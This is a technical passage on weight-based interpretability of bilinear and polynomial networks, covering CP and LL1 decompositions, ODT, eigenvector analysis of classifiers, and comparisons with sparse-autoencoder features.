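The procedure does not force aₕ and bₕ to be equal, but if the decomposition is unique, they must be parallel, because swapping A and B gives another decomposition of the same symmetric tensor. Terms whose a and b are clearly not parallel therefore suggest that squares are the wrong model or that the fit has not converged. The same alternation works for LL1 if each term is given several columns in A and B.

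Choosing R is harder than choosing where to truncate an eigendecomposition. The best fit with ten terms need not contain the best fit with nine, so one has to repeat the whole computation for each R. For a layer of squared units, the number of hidden units is an upper limit on R, and the rank of any flattening of the tensor is a lower limit. Between these limits, one can look for the R beyond which extra terms don't reduce the error much, or beyond which the terms differ between runs. For LL1, one also has to limit the rank of the blocks. If that limit is as high as the number of inputs, any set of independent output vectors that spans the outputs gives an exact decomposition, so the blocks can't be used to determine which vectors are the right ones.

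No step of the alternation can increase the error, but the process may stop at a local minimum or spend thousands of iterations on a plateau. A worse problem is that the best approximation may not exist, which Solomonik, in *Tensor Decomposition*, calls degeneracy. Consider y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = 2x₁x₂. Exact reproduction takes three squares, but two come as close as we like:

(0, 1/ε) · (x₁ + εx₂)² + (1, −1/ε) · x₁² = (x₁², 2x₁x₂ + εx₂²)

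The error, εx₂², shrinks with ε, while the output vectors grow without limit. At ε = 0.01 they are (0, 100) and (1, −100), and the two input directions are about half a degree apart. An algorithm that fits two squares will keep moving towards larger and larger terms that almost cancel. Read separately, each term would look like a very strong feature, although their combined effect on ordinary inputs is not large. Penalising the size of the terms stops the growth but makes the fit worse. The problem arises here because each term has to be a square. Two bilinear units, x₁ · x₁ and x₁ · 2x₂, compute the layer exactly, and so do two LL1 terms.

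Finding the decomposition is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast on every case. However, Borsoi and colleagues report that local optimisation performs well in practice and that fast algorithms exist under some conditions. The strongest results on recovering the terms from a slightly perturbed tensor assume nearly orthogonal factors. This makes them less useful for interpretability, because eigenvectors already approximate nearly orthogonal features well.

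### Few experiments on trained weights

Almost no one has tried CP or LL1 decompositions on the layers they would suit. In 2024, Pearce and colleagues described extracting features from the weights of tensor-based models as "less explored", and none of the three interpretability works that Tarasov and colleagues counted in August 2026 fits either decomposition to a trained layer. There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that does this and then interprets the terms. The case for CP and LL1 rests on mathematics and on their record in signal processing. No one yet knows whether the terms fitted to a trained layer would be easier to interpret than its hidden units, or whether repeated fits would produce the same terms.

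The closest applications build the low-rank form into a model before training. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) trains polynomial classifiers on language model activations to detect harmful prompts. It writes the coefficients of each degree k as a symmetric CP decomposition, so the classifier's score is a sum of terms λₕ(uₕᵀz)ᵏ, where z is the activation vector. On four models with up to 30 billion parameters, these classifiers matched or beat small neural networks of the same size. The vectors uₕ are available without factoring, but whether they are meaningful depends on the degree. Because the classifier has a single output, its quadratic part is one matrix, and many other sets of vectors would give the same scores. From the third degree on, the vectors can be unique. The polynomial autoencoder PolySAE also has a low-rank tensor in its decoder. Tarasov and colleagues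 report that this tensor adds about 3% to the autoencoder's parameters on GPT-2 small.

Another idea is to apply sparse dictionary learning, the principle behind SAEs, to the layer tensor itself. One would look for a large dictionary of input directions vₚ, possibly more than there are dimensions, and for a core tensor with few nonzero entries:

Qₖ ≈ Σₚ Σₛ Cₖₚₛ vₚvₛᵀ

CP with squares is the special case in which each direction may combine only with itself. A sparse core would also allow a direction to take part in several products, which seems more realistic for a feature such as "mentions a dog". In the two-slice example, all eight entries of the core are nonzero in the original coordinates, but only two are needed with the true input directions and their output vectors. Preferring sparsity would therefore pick out the right one of the many equivalent Tucker decompositions, which gives some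 reason for optimism. But the search is non-convex, and nobody seems to have published a test of it on a trained bilinear layer.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan et al., 2026) replaces a model's attention and MLP matrices with products of sparse factors. One variant uses no data, although replacing all the matrices at once required fine-tuning the nonzero values. Goodfire, an interpretability company, split the 24 weight matrices of a network into about 10,000 subcomponents, many of which activate in coherent contexts. Both methods work on networks that are not polynomial, a considerable practical advantage. But they factor matrices, which describe linear maps, so the factors alone do not show which pairs of input directions a layer multiplies together.

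## Several layers at once

Factoring a single layer gives directions in that layer's input. In a deep network, this input is the output of an earlier layer, so we still have to work out what the earlier layers compute along each direction. Researchers have tried two ways of doing this from the weights. One applies eigendecomposition repeatedly, working back from the output. The other, ODT, factors all the layers together.

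### Unfolding the network into a tree

The output of a bilinear layer is quadratic in its input, so stacking a second layer on top gives degree four. Each further layer doubles the degree, so L layers compute polynomials of degree up to 2ᴸ. Without biases, every term would have exactly this degree. Dooms and colleagues prepend a constant 1 to the input to allow lower-degree terms, because many real problems depend on them.

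The tensor of such a polynomial has one output side and 2ᴸ input sides. A classifier with three bilinear layers of width 256 and ten classes has a tensor of 10 · 257⁸ entries, or about 2 · 10²⁰, which no computer can store. According to a discussion under *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran into the same exponential growth in 2022 when it split ordinary networks into terms of different degree.

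Fortunately, the entries are far from independent. If the first layer computes z = A(x, x) and the second computes y = B(z, z), then

y = B(A(x, x), A(x, x))

This expression forms a tree, with B at the root, two copies of A below it and four copies of x as the leaves. With L layers the tree has 2ᴸ leaves, but all the tensors at one level are copies of each other, so only L different layer tensors need to be stored. In the example, each has about 17 million entries. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that the number of sides grows exponentially with depth, while the number of stored coefficients grows linearly.

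A tensor network is a large tensor written as small tensors joined along shared sides. *A gentle introduction to tensor networks* (2025) considers tensors with thousands of sides. The decompositions from the previous sections don't work as well at this size. The core of a Tucker decomposition has one side for each side of the tensor, so even two directions per side make the core impossibly large. A CP decomposition might fit in memory but would need far too many parameters. A tree of small tensors avoids both problems by combining only a few sides at a time.

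However, the same function can have different tensors, depending on how the network computes it. One network can compute x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiply them in its second. Another can compute x₁x₂ and then square it. Both output x₁²x₂², but their unfolded tensors have their nonzero entries in entirely different positions, even after we symmetrise every layer. Averaging over all orderings of the leaves would make the tensors equal, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues explain that this would require building the full tensor and would destroy the tree. Factoring the tree therefore describes how the network computes its function as well as what the function is, which suits interpretability because the intermediate steps are of interest.

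### Eigenvectors of eigenvectors

Pearce and colleagues proposed the simpler method in their earlier paper. It starts with an output direction u, such as the weights for one digit's score, and finds the eigenvectors vᵢ of its interaction matrix in the last layer. Each vᵢ is a direction in the output of the layer before, so it can serve as an output direction there, with its own interaction matrix and eigenvectors wᵢⱼ. For two layers this gives

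score = Σᵢ λᵢ (Σⱼ μᵢⱼ (wᵢⱼᵀx)²)²

where λᵢ are the eigenvalues in the second layer and μᵢⱼ those in the first. The formula is exact, and it shows where features interact. Two directions wᵢⱼ with the same parent vᵢ meet when the second layer squares the inner sum, while directions with different parents never meet.

Pearce and colleagues tried this on a two-layer MNIST classifier of width 300. For most digits the second layer had one prominent positive eigenvalue and one prominent negative one. The first-layer eigenvectors below these two followed a pattern, which they illustrated with the digits 6 and 9. For the digit 6, it was:

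| Second-layer eigenvector | First-layer eigenvectors with μ > 0 | First-layer eigenvectors with μ < 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive (λ > 0) | Sharp lines specific to a 6 | Vague shapes unlike a 6 |
| Negative (λ < 0) | Sharp lines unlike a 6 | Vague shapes resembling a 6 |

They hypothesize that this helps the network tell real 6s from similar digits. A different digit that roughly resembles a 6 activates the vague 6-like shapes under the negative eigenvector, which lowers the score. A real 6 also activates the sharp lines under the positive eigenvector, strongly enough to outweigh that reduction.

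We can make the hypothesis more precise with some algebra. Suppose the two second-layer eigenvalues are equal in size, and ignore the others. The score is then proportional to a difference of two squares, which factors into

[(sharp 6 + vague 6) − (sharp other + vague other)] × [(sharp 6 + sharp other) − (vague 6 + vague other)]

where each name stands for the total activation of that group. One bracket measures whether the image looks more like a 6 than like something else, and the other whether the evidence is sharp or vague. A high score needs both. The formula also has an odd consequence. An image with only vague shapes unlike a 6 makes both brackets negative, which raises the score for 6 unless other eigenvectors cancel it. Nobody has tested the hypothesis by removing these directions.

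A drawback of this method is that the number of directions grows exponentially with depth. Each of the d eigenvectors in the last layer has d eigenvectors in the layer below, so L layers give dᴸ input directions for every output direction. The two-layer classifier has up to 90,000 per digit, and a four-layer network of the same width would have up to 8.1 billion. Most of these directions must be redundant, because they all lie in the same 300-dimensional space. Pearce and colleagues expected the method to be useful for studying small models but not realistic ones.

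### ODT step by step

ODT avoids this growth by finding one set of directions that all outputs share for each connection between layers. A network of width h then has at most h directions per connection, however deep it is.

The algorithm works because hidden coordinates are arbitrary. If we multiply a layer's output by any invertible matrix and undo this at both inputs of the next layer, the network still computes the same function. The same freedom made Tucker decompositions ambiguous, and Borsoi and colleagues note that tree decompositions are not unique either. Dooms and colleagues use this freedom to choose coordinates sorted by their importance to the whole network, in four steps.

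1. Make each layer orthogonal, from the input up. Flatten the layer tensor into a matrix F with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs. Factor it as F = RW, where R is a small square matrix and the rows of W are orthogonal and have length 1. Keep W as the new layer and absorb R into both inputs of the next layer. Start with the embedding, and absorb the R of the last bilinear layer into the unembedding matrix U, which produces the class scores.
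2. Compute a Gram matrix for each connection, from the output down. The one at the top is UᵀU. If G is the Gram matrix above a layer, the one below it is Σₖ Σₙ GₖₙQₖQₙ, where the Qₖ are the interaction matrices of the orthogonalised layer.
3. Diagonalise each Gram matrix. Its eigenvectors are the new directions for that connection, and its eigenvalues are their squared singular values, which measure their importance.
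4. Truncate. Keep the most important directions at each connection and rewrite the layers on either side in terms of them.

After step 1, the remaining steps take little computation. Once the layers below a connection are orthogonal, they no longer stretch or shrink anything, so only the layers above determine how important a direction is. All copies of a connection in the unfolded tree also have the same Gram matrix, so one computation per layer is enough.

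The formula in step 2 resembles the sum Σₖ Qₖ² that gives the shared input directions of HOSVD, but ODT weights each output of the layer by its effect on the rest of the network.

An example shows why these weights matter. Suppose the first layer computes z₁ = 100x₁², z₂ = x₂² and z₃ = 0.01x₃², and the second layer computes y = 0.000001z₁² + z₂² + 100z₃².

| Hidden value | Strength in the first layer | Coefficient in the second layer | Singular value in ODT |
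|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 100 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| z₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| z₃ | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 |

z₁ looks most important from the first layer alone, and z₃ from the second layer alone. Step 1 of ODT moves the first layer's strengths of 100, 1 and 0.01 into the second layer, whose coefficients become 0.01, 1 and 0.01. This correctly ranks z₂ first, since multiplying out the layers gives y = 0.01x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + 0.01x₃⁴.

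Dooms and colleagues give the running time as O(L·h⁴). The time is linear in the depth L because the algorithm passes through the layers once in each direction, and the h⁴ comes from factoring a matrix of size h × h². In practice, memory is the bottleneck because storing a full layer tensor takes O(h³) space.

It should be possible to avoid this. Step 1 needs only the matrix R, which we can compute from the small matrix FFᵀ. Both FFᵀ and the sum in step 2 have formulas in terms of L, R and D, like those for HOSVD, that don't require building the tensor. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use such a formula, layer by layer from the input up, to compare two whole networks. Working from FFᵀ loses some numerical accuracy, because it squares the singular values and small ones may get lost in rounding.

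### What the error bound covers

Dooms and colleagues bound the truncation error by adapting a proof for the hierarchical SVD, an older method for tree-shaped tensors. A network with L bilinear layers has 2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1 connections in its unfolded tree, counting copies. Suppose the squared singular values discarded at each connection sum to at most a fraction ε²/(2ᴸ⁺¹ − 1) of the sum of all squared singular values at that connection. Then the truncated network's tensor differs from the original by at most a fraction ε of the original's size. Size here is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

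Each added layer roughly halves the share of the squared size that one can discard at each connection. For an error of 10%, that share is about 0.07% in a three-layer network and about 0.0005% in a ten-layer network.

The bound covers the polynomial's coefficients, but not the loss or the accuracy. Dooms and colleagues leave bounding the loss to future work. In the example above, dropping x₁ and x₃ changes the tensor by only 1.4%. But if x₁ is typically around 10 and x₂ around 1, the truncated network would be wrong on nearly every input, because the discarded term 0.01x₁⁴ is about 100 while the remaining term x₂⁴ is about 1.

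For a single input, the bound on the tensor limits the change in the output to ε times the size of the tensor times ‖x̃‖^(2ᴸ), where x̃ is the input with a constant 1 prepended. With three layers, doubling the length of x̃ makes this limit 256 times larger.

The same growth makes deep stacks hard to train. In a tutorial, CompInterp, the research group behind ODT, explains that the activations leaving a bilinear layer can be as large as the square of those entering it, so training becomes unstable after a few layers. Dividing by an average taken over many inputs is not enough if the inputs vary a lot in size, so the group recommends normalising each input separately. But dividing by a number that depends on the input is not a polynomial operation, so it breaks the exact description ODT relies on. Dooms and colleagues analysed a network that divides by an average, which they could fold into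 the weights after training.

### The house-number classifier

Dooms and colleagues tested ODT on a classifier for SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. The classifier had three bilinear layers of width 256, and they trained it on greyscale images with added noise. It reached about 85% accuracy, compared with 87.3% for a ReLU network of the same depth.

ODT removed about 70% of the dimensions without lowering accuracy, and about 90% with a small drop. The loss dipped at around 90% instead of rising steadily as ODT removed more dimensions. The paper's guess is that the network consists of a core that generalises and a long tail of spurious correlations, so that removing part of the tail unbalances the network while removing all of it helps.

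They also compared ODT with a separate SVD of each layer. The effective dimension summarises how many directions carry most of the weight at a connection.

| Connection | Effective dimension, layer-by-layer SVD | Effective dimension, ODT |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to class scores | 229.2 | 5.7 |

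The difference is large, but part of it would appear in any network of this shape. The unembedding reads only ten directions from layer 3, one per class, so at most ten of the 256 dimensions at the last connection can affect the output. An SVD of layer 3 alone cannot detect this. The other 246 dimensions are about a quarter of all the dimensions in the network, and ODT could discard them even before training.

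The very low numbers for the first two connections are partly due to the constant input, which accounts for much of the weight there. Without the constant, the effective dimension is about 14 at every connection, still far below the SVD figures. Dooms and colleagues believe this value reflects the complexity of the dataset.

The surviving directions were readable. At the input they resembled edge detectors and rough digits. The constant also got its own direction, although the algorithm doesn't require this.

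### Nearly linear early layers

In the first two layers, about 90% of the interaction matrices' norm was in the row and column for the constant, which hold the linear effects. These layers therefore mostly add up a few of the directions below them, and only the third layer combines its inputs in a more complex way.

Dooms and colleagues used this to obtain pictures of digits by tracing the top eigenvectors for each class in the third layer back to the pixels through the linear part of the earlier layers. The first positive eigenvector usually showed a typical example of the digit, and the second showed its most distinctive stroke. As with MNIST, negative eigenvectors showed strokes that would turn the digit into another, such as a line that closes the top of a 5 so that it looks like a 9. In one image of a 3 that resembled a 9, the direction with the largest positive effect belonged to the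 9, but many small negative contributions kept the score for 9 just below the score for 3.

This last step depends heavily on the layers being nearly linear. In general, a direction in the third layer's input is a degree-four polynomial in the pixels, which no single picture can represent, so one would have to go back to the branching tree of eigenvectors. Orthogonalisation, ranking and truncation do not need linear layers, but a more nonlinear network might have less low-rank structure to find.

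SVHN may also need little depth. Dooms and colleagues trained networks with one to four bilinear layers, which reached 83.8%, 84.2%, 85.4% and 86.5% accuracy, while a purely linear model reached only 23%. One bilinear layer accounts for nearly all of the improvement over the linear model, and going from one layer to three adds only 1.6 percentage points. The network may therefore have learned to solve the task with roughly one nonlinear layer, with the others almost linear.

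A direct test would be to delete the nonlinear entries of the first two layers and measure the accuracy again. The 90% figure describes only the weights, so it doesn't show how much these entries matter on real inputs. If activations are typically larger than 1, their products contribute more than the figure implies. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to involve complex interactions across layers that are harder to interpret.

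### Few directions, many connections

Even a network with few directions can be hard to understand if every direction interacts with every other. A layer with r input and r output directions has r · r(r + 1)/2 coefficients. That is 1,470 for 14 directions and about 231,000 for 77, the number left after removing 70% of 256 dimensions. In the SVHN network, most coefficients of the first two layers were close to zero because those layers were almost linear, but the third layer was denser.

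One could rotate the surviving directions to make more of the coefficients zero, but ODT's directions are orthogonal, and rotating them keeps them so. Suppose a layer has three outputs, each the square of one feature, and the features lie in a plane at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. Described with the features themselves, the layer needs three directions and three coefficients. Two orthogonal directions are enough to span the plane, but a feature at angle θ to the first of them then becomes

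(cos θ · v₁ᵀx + sin θ · v₂ᵀx)²

which has three coefficients unless the feature lies along v₁ or v₂. Only one of the three features can do so at a time, so the layer needs at least seven coefficients. We can have few directions or few connections, but orthogonality rules out the description with three of each.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) offers a way to compare such alternatives. It measures the complexity of a decomposition by the number of bits needed to describe its parts and the wiring between them. In its example, a small classifier takes 2,096 bits as one dense matrix but 1,744 bits as several smaller parts, because the simpler parts save more bits than the extra wiring adds. By this standard, the repeated eigendecomposition has the simplest possible parts, each of which interacts only with itself, but its wiring grows exponentially.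 ODT has little wiring between layers, but its parts can be dense.

The framework also describes how layer-by-layer methods miss structure that spans several layers, because they require each part of a decomposition to match one part of the original network. Gauderis and colleagues contrast these with global methods, which only have to preserve the behaviour of the whole network but may lose the link to its original components. ODT ranks directions globally but keeps this link, because before truncation each of its layers is an original layer in new coordinates.

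Counting bits does not settle which description is better, though. In the example with three features, suppose each direction takes one number per input and each coefficient takes one number. With two inputs, the overlapping features take 9 numbers and the orthogonal directions take 11. With 1,000 inputs, the overlapping features take 3,003 and the orthogonal directions take 2,007, so the orthogonal description becomes the shorter one even though the layer does the same thing.

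Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter description need not be easier to understand. Under their "parsimony criterion", a compression is acceptable only if the bits saved outweigh any added difficulty in interpreting the parts. They treat that difficulty as subjective and do not measure it. Instead, they suggest choosing a code that gives short descriptions to structure people expect to find interpretable, such as sparse or low-dimensional structure. They also cite a theorem that deep networks can efficiently approximate functions built from many small pieces, each with only a few inputs. The theorem gives some hope that sparse descriptions exist, but it doesn't show how to find them in trained weights.

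The paper is theoretical. It names tensor networks as a possible way to compute these quantities, with ODT as an early result. CompInterp's publication list, which runs to May 2026, includes no later experiment with ODT, so the evidence for it still comes from one small image classifier.

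## Comparing the directions with features found from activations

Most of the evidence that weight-derived directions are meaningful has come from images of digits and clothes. A language model's directions can't be viewed as images, so researchers compare them with the features a sparse autoencoder finds in the model's activations.

Eigenvectors can agree with SAE features in different ways. A few eigenvectors may predict how strongly an SAE feature fires, a single eigenvector may point the same way as a single SAE direction, or a group of eigenvectors may span the same subspace as a group of SAE directions.

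Eigenvectors can predict a layer's output without matching the features an SAE finds. Suppose an SAE trained on the inputs of the layer y = x₁x₂ has found the two features x₁ and x₂. The layer's two eigenvectors predict the output exactly and span the same plane as the features. But they are the sum and the difference of the features, so each has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with either one. An eigenvector can also match an SAE direction but have such a small eigenvalue that it predicts almost nothing. Nearly all the published results for bilinear language models are about prediction.

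### The layer tensor in terms of SAE features

Pearce and colleagues use two SAEs, one trained on the layer's input and one on its output. The input SAE approximates x as Σₐ zₐfₐ, where fₐ is the dictionary direction of feature a and zₐ is its strength. The output SAE detects its feature c with an encoder direction e_c, so the strength of that feature is ReLU(e_cᵀy). Taking e_c as the output direction gives an interaction matrix Q_c, and substituting the input features gives

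z_c = ReLU(Σₐ Σ_b T̃_cab zₐz_b), with T̃_cab = fₐᵀQ_c f_b

The entry T̃_caa multiplies the square of input feature a's strength, giving the effect of a on its own. For two different features a and b, T̃_cab appears twice in the sum, so the pair contributes 2T̃_cab zₐz_b. If T̃_cab is large and both T̃_caa and T̃_cbb are negligible, the output feature responds only when a and b occur together.

In the smallest language model that Pearce and colleagues studied, the layer has 512 inputs and each dictionary has 2,048 features. The rewritten matrix for each output feature therefore has about 2.1 million distinct entries, compared with 131,328 in Q_c. But these SAEs allow only 30 features to be active at once, so at most 465 of those entries matter for any one input.

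The entries depend on the dictionary as well as on the layer. For y = x₁x₂, take an input dictionary with three directions, f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (1, 1)/√2. The rewritten matrix is

[[0, 0.5, 0.35], [0.5, 0, 0.35], [0.35, 0.35, 0.5]]

The SAE can encode the input (1, 1) as f₁ and f₂ with strength 1 each, or as f₃ alone with strength √2. The output is 1 either way, but it comes from an interaction between two features in the first encoding and from a single feature in the second. The layer's weights are the same in both cases, so the explanation we get depends on how the SAE was trained.

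The rewriting is also inexact if the input SAE leaves a remainder r, so that x = Σₐ zₐfₐ + r, because the sum above then misses the terms 2Σₐ zₐfₐᵀQ_c r and rᵀQ_c r. The choice of e_c matters too. The encoder direction is the right one for explaining when an output feature fires, while the decoder direction, which the SAE uses to rebuild the activation, would explain a different quantity. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured the cosine between the two directions in SAEs for language models. The average was about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma-2-9B and about 0.55 in early layers. The values for Llama-3.1-8B were well below Gemma's.

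### How many eigenvectors an SAE feature needs

With the output SAE alone, one can find the eigenvectors of Q_c instead of using the input dictionary. Pearce and colleagues did this for three transformers with bilinear layers, at a layer about two thirds of the way through each model.

| Parameters | Transformer layers | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| 33 million | 6 | TinyStories, about 2 billion tokens |
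| 162 million | 12 | FineWeb (web pages), about 32 billion tokens |
| 335 million | 16 | FineWeb, about 32 billion tokens |

For each output feature, they kept the top few eigenvectors, computed the truncated sum Σᵢ λᵢ(vᵢᵀx)² and correlated it with the feature's actual strength. The correlation averaged about 0.65 with one eigenvector and rose steadily as they added more. With two, it was above 0.75 for most features. In scatter plots of nine randomly chosen features, the approximation often followed the strongest activations well.

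These correlations are high for one or two directions out of hundreds, though a correlation of 0.65 explains only 42% of the variance and 0.75 explains 56%. The encoders had no bias, so the full set of eigenvectors reproduces an active feature exactly. The correlation must therefore reach 1 when all the eigenvectors are included, and the finding is that one or two are enough to bring it most of the way there. The second eigenvector is expected to help, because a product of two different directions always has one positive and one negative eigenvalue.

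Pearce and colleagues computed the correlations only over inputs on which the feature was active. They report that correlations are generally lower when other inputs are included, because noise dominates the inactive values. But leaving those inputs out means that an approximation can score well even if it is often large when the feature is inactive. Such false alarms could be common, since with 30 of 2,048 features active at a time, the average feature in the smallest model is inactive on about 98.5% of inputs.

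The method used weights alone only for the step from output direction to eigenvectors. The output directions came from SAEs trained on about 150 million tokens of activations, and Pearce and colleagues list this dependence among their limitations. HOSVD can find output directions from the weights, but they demonstrated it only on MNIST.

The main test also lacks a comparison with arbitrary output directions. If all the layer's inputs shared a large component, a few eigenvectors might predict the output along almost any direction, even one that wasn't a feature. Repeating the test with random vectors in place of e_c would check for this and take little compute.

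### Longer SAE training and the choice of yardstick

Pearce and colleagues ran another experiment that comes close to such a control. They trained five SAEs on the output of layer 12 of the 335-million-parameter model, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated each SAE feature with two eigenvectors.

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
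| Share of the model's loss recovered | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Mean correlation with two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

The correlation more than tripled over training, while the usual measures of SAE quality barely changed. In the SAEs with little training, the features fell into two groups, one approximated well and the other badly, and longer training shifted features towards the higher correlations. How often a feature fired was only weakly related to how well the eigenvectors approximated it. Since SAE directions start out random, the low early correlations suggest that not every output direction has a low-rank interaction matrix.

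The eigenvectors' match with the SAE improved from poor to fairly good only because the SAE changed, since the language model's weights and the method stayed the same. The score therefore measures how far the SAE has converged at least as much as it measures the eigenvectors. The last doubling still added 0.07, and nobody knows where the score would level off. Even 0.59 is below the figures in the main test, perhaps because these dictionaries were four times as wide relative to the layer.

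Two studies of ordinary language models fit this picture. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting point. The SAEs' directions became more similar with longer training and less similar with larger dictionaries. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) observed that the training loss levels off early, while the dictionary directions are still close to their random starting values, so reconstruction error is apparently a poor guide to whether the directions have settled.

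Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on data whose true features were known. They built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE 3,200 dictionary entries. When some features were much rarer than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them the most frequent. The TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of active features per input, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. Pearce and colleagues used TopK SAEs, so their reference comes from the best of the four designs, though it would still miss many rare features.

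Low rank is an imperfect sign that an SAE feature is real, because it shows that the layer computes the feature simply but not that the feature has a single meaning. Each hidden unit of a bilinear layer has an interaction matrix of rank at most two, so an SAE feature that mostly read off one hidden unit would score very well, even if that unit responded to many unrelated things. Neither method is enough to confirm the other's results, but a direction found by both an SAE and an eigendecomposition is better supported than one found by only one of them.

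### The negation circuit

Pearce and colleagues worked through one case in detail, which they describe as cherry-picked. In layer 4 of the 33-million-parameter model, two output features have nearly opposite decoder directions (cosine −0.975). Both fire on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". The "not-good" feature raises the scores of positive words such as "good" and "safe", and the "not-bad" feature raises those of negative words such as "bad" and "hurt".

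They rewrote the interaction matrix of the not-good feature in terms of input SAE features and looked at the 15 strongest interactions. Features for negation interacted strongly with features that make negative words more likely, but neither kind had much effect by itself. One feature that makes positive words more likely interacted with the opposite sign. The layer computes something close to a logical AND. If the text contains a negation and the model is favouring a negative word, the not-good feature fires and makes a positive word more likely.

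The matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. To see why an AND produces such a pair, suppose that negation and negative sentiment have orthogonal directions, that the input has components n and s along them, and that the two eigenvectors are their normalised sum and difference. The two eigenvectors then contribute

0.62 · (n + s)²/2 − 0.66 · (n − s)²/2 = 1.28ns − 0.02(n² + s²)

The result is −0.02 when one of n and s is 1 and the other is 0, and 1.24 when both are 1. This is the same cancellation as in x₁x₂.

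This explanation only approximates the actual model. The sum of the two contributions had a correlation of 0.66 with the not-good feature overall, and 0.76 when the feature was active. The sum therefore explains a little over half of the variance in those cases, and the smaller eigenvalues account for the rest.

Pearce and colleagues also plotted the input features by their cosine with the two eigenvectors, which is the paper's only direct comparison of eigenvectors with SAE directions. The features formed clusters that lined up with directions whose meaning was known independently, such as the difference between the output weights for "bad" and "good", and the layer's input for a text that begins with "not". As the formula would suggest, the clusters lay between the two eigenvectors rather than along either one. Someone who had only the eigenvectors and read each as a feature would have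 found "negation plus negative sentiment" and "negation minus negative sentiment".

Combining the two eigenvectors into a product of two linear factors, as for a single bilinear unit, gives a closer match from the weights alone. In the idealised version above, the factors are within one degree of the negation and sentiment directions. Comparing these factors with SAE features would be a fairer test of the weights than comparing the eigenvectors, at least for output features with two dominant eigenvalues of opposite sign.

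### Bilinear autoencoders and features that fill a subspace

These comparisons all assume that a feature is a single direction, but some features may need several. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) writes an activation as x = Σᵢ Sᵢfᵢ, where the columns of Sᵢ span the subspace of feature i and fᵢ is a vector with a few entries instead of a single strength. For instance, the days of the week could lie on a circle in a plane. An ordinary SAE has no dictionary entry for a circle, so it covers the circle with many directions, each active on one arc.

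A one-to-one match is impossible when the two methods return different numbers of directions for the same plane. Suppose an SAE covers a circle with eight evenly spaced directions, while a weight-based method returns two orthogonal axes. Any axis is within 22.5 degrees of an SAE direction, so both axes have a match with a cosine of at least 0.92. But at most four of the eight SAE directions can coincide with an axis, and the other four then have a cosine of only 0.71 with the nearest axis. The score therefore depends on which list we start from, even though both methods found the same plane.

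Bilinear autoencoders are designed to represent such a feature as one unit. Like SAEs, they learn from a model's activations. But each of their features, or latents, is a quadratic function zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx, and they rebuild the matrix of products xxᵀ instead of x:

xxᵀ ≈ Σᵢ zᵢWᵢ

For a model with 1,024 dimensions, this matrix has about a million entries, but training never has to form the reconstruction. If K is the matrix of inner products ⟨Wᵢ, Wⱼ⟩, the squared error multiplies out to

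‖Σᵢ zᵢWᵢ − xxᵀ‖² = zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴

The middle term is simple because ⟨Wᵢ, xxᵀ⟩ is zᵢ. After training, diagonalising each Wᵢ shows which directions it combines, without further data. A single latent can thus correspond to an ellipsoid or a hyperboloid in activation space. Squaring also removes the sign, so one latent can cover two opposite directions. An SAE needs two features to cover both, such as not-good and not-bad, but it can distinguish between the two directions.

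*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* compares three kinds of latent on Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. An atomic latent responds to a single direction, a composite latent combines a small selection of directions, and a quadratic latent can combine any number. Quadratic latents gave the best reconstruction and atomic latents the worst in every layer tested. Results on two other models of about a billion parameters were consistent with this. So products of activations contain structure that single directions don't capture.

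The number of dimensions a typical feature fills is less clear. Five dimensions captured most composite latents well, but most quadratic latents used nearly all the dimensions available. The composite version allows only 0.1% of the possible connections between 8,192 latents and 16,384 hidden units, an average of about 16 units per latent. The low dimension of composite latents is therefore partly a result of this constraint, and according to the paper, this structure does not emerge unless explicitly required.

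Some of the subspaces are easy to read. One places uses of "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. Another separates "in" before a time from "in" before a place. Others are accidental groupings. One of the first four latents that Dooms and Gauderis displayed without selection combined words like "world" and "global" with words like "believe" and "think", probably because two unrelated features happened to share a subspace.

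We can't expect directions found from the weights to match an autoencoder's latents one by one, because the autoencoders disagree with each other about individual latents even when trained on the same data. Across runs that differed only in how strongly they rewarded sparsity, individual latents agreed by 15–50%. The overall reconstruction, which doesn't depend on how an autoencoder divides the space into latents, agreed by more than 90% when sparsity was similar. The title of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes the same contrast for ordinary SAEs. The agreement between reconstructions is not very surprising, because any two methods that compress the same activations well must keep the directions in which those activations vary most.

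Despite their name, bilinear autoencoders do not test the weight-based methods, because one reads the geometry from the autoencoder's weights rather than the language model's. Those weights describe how activations are arranged, while an interaction matrix describes what a layer does with them.

### A matching test with a chance baseline

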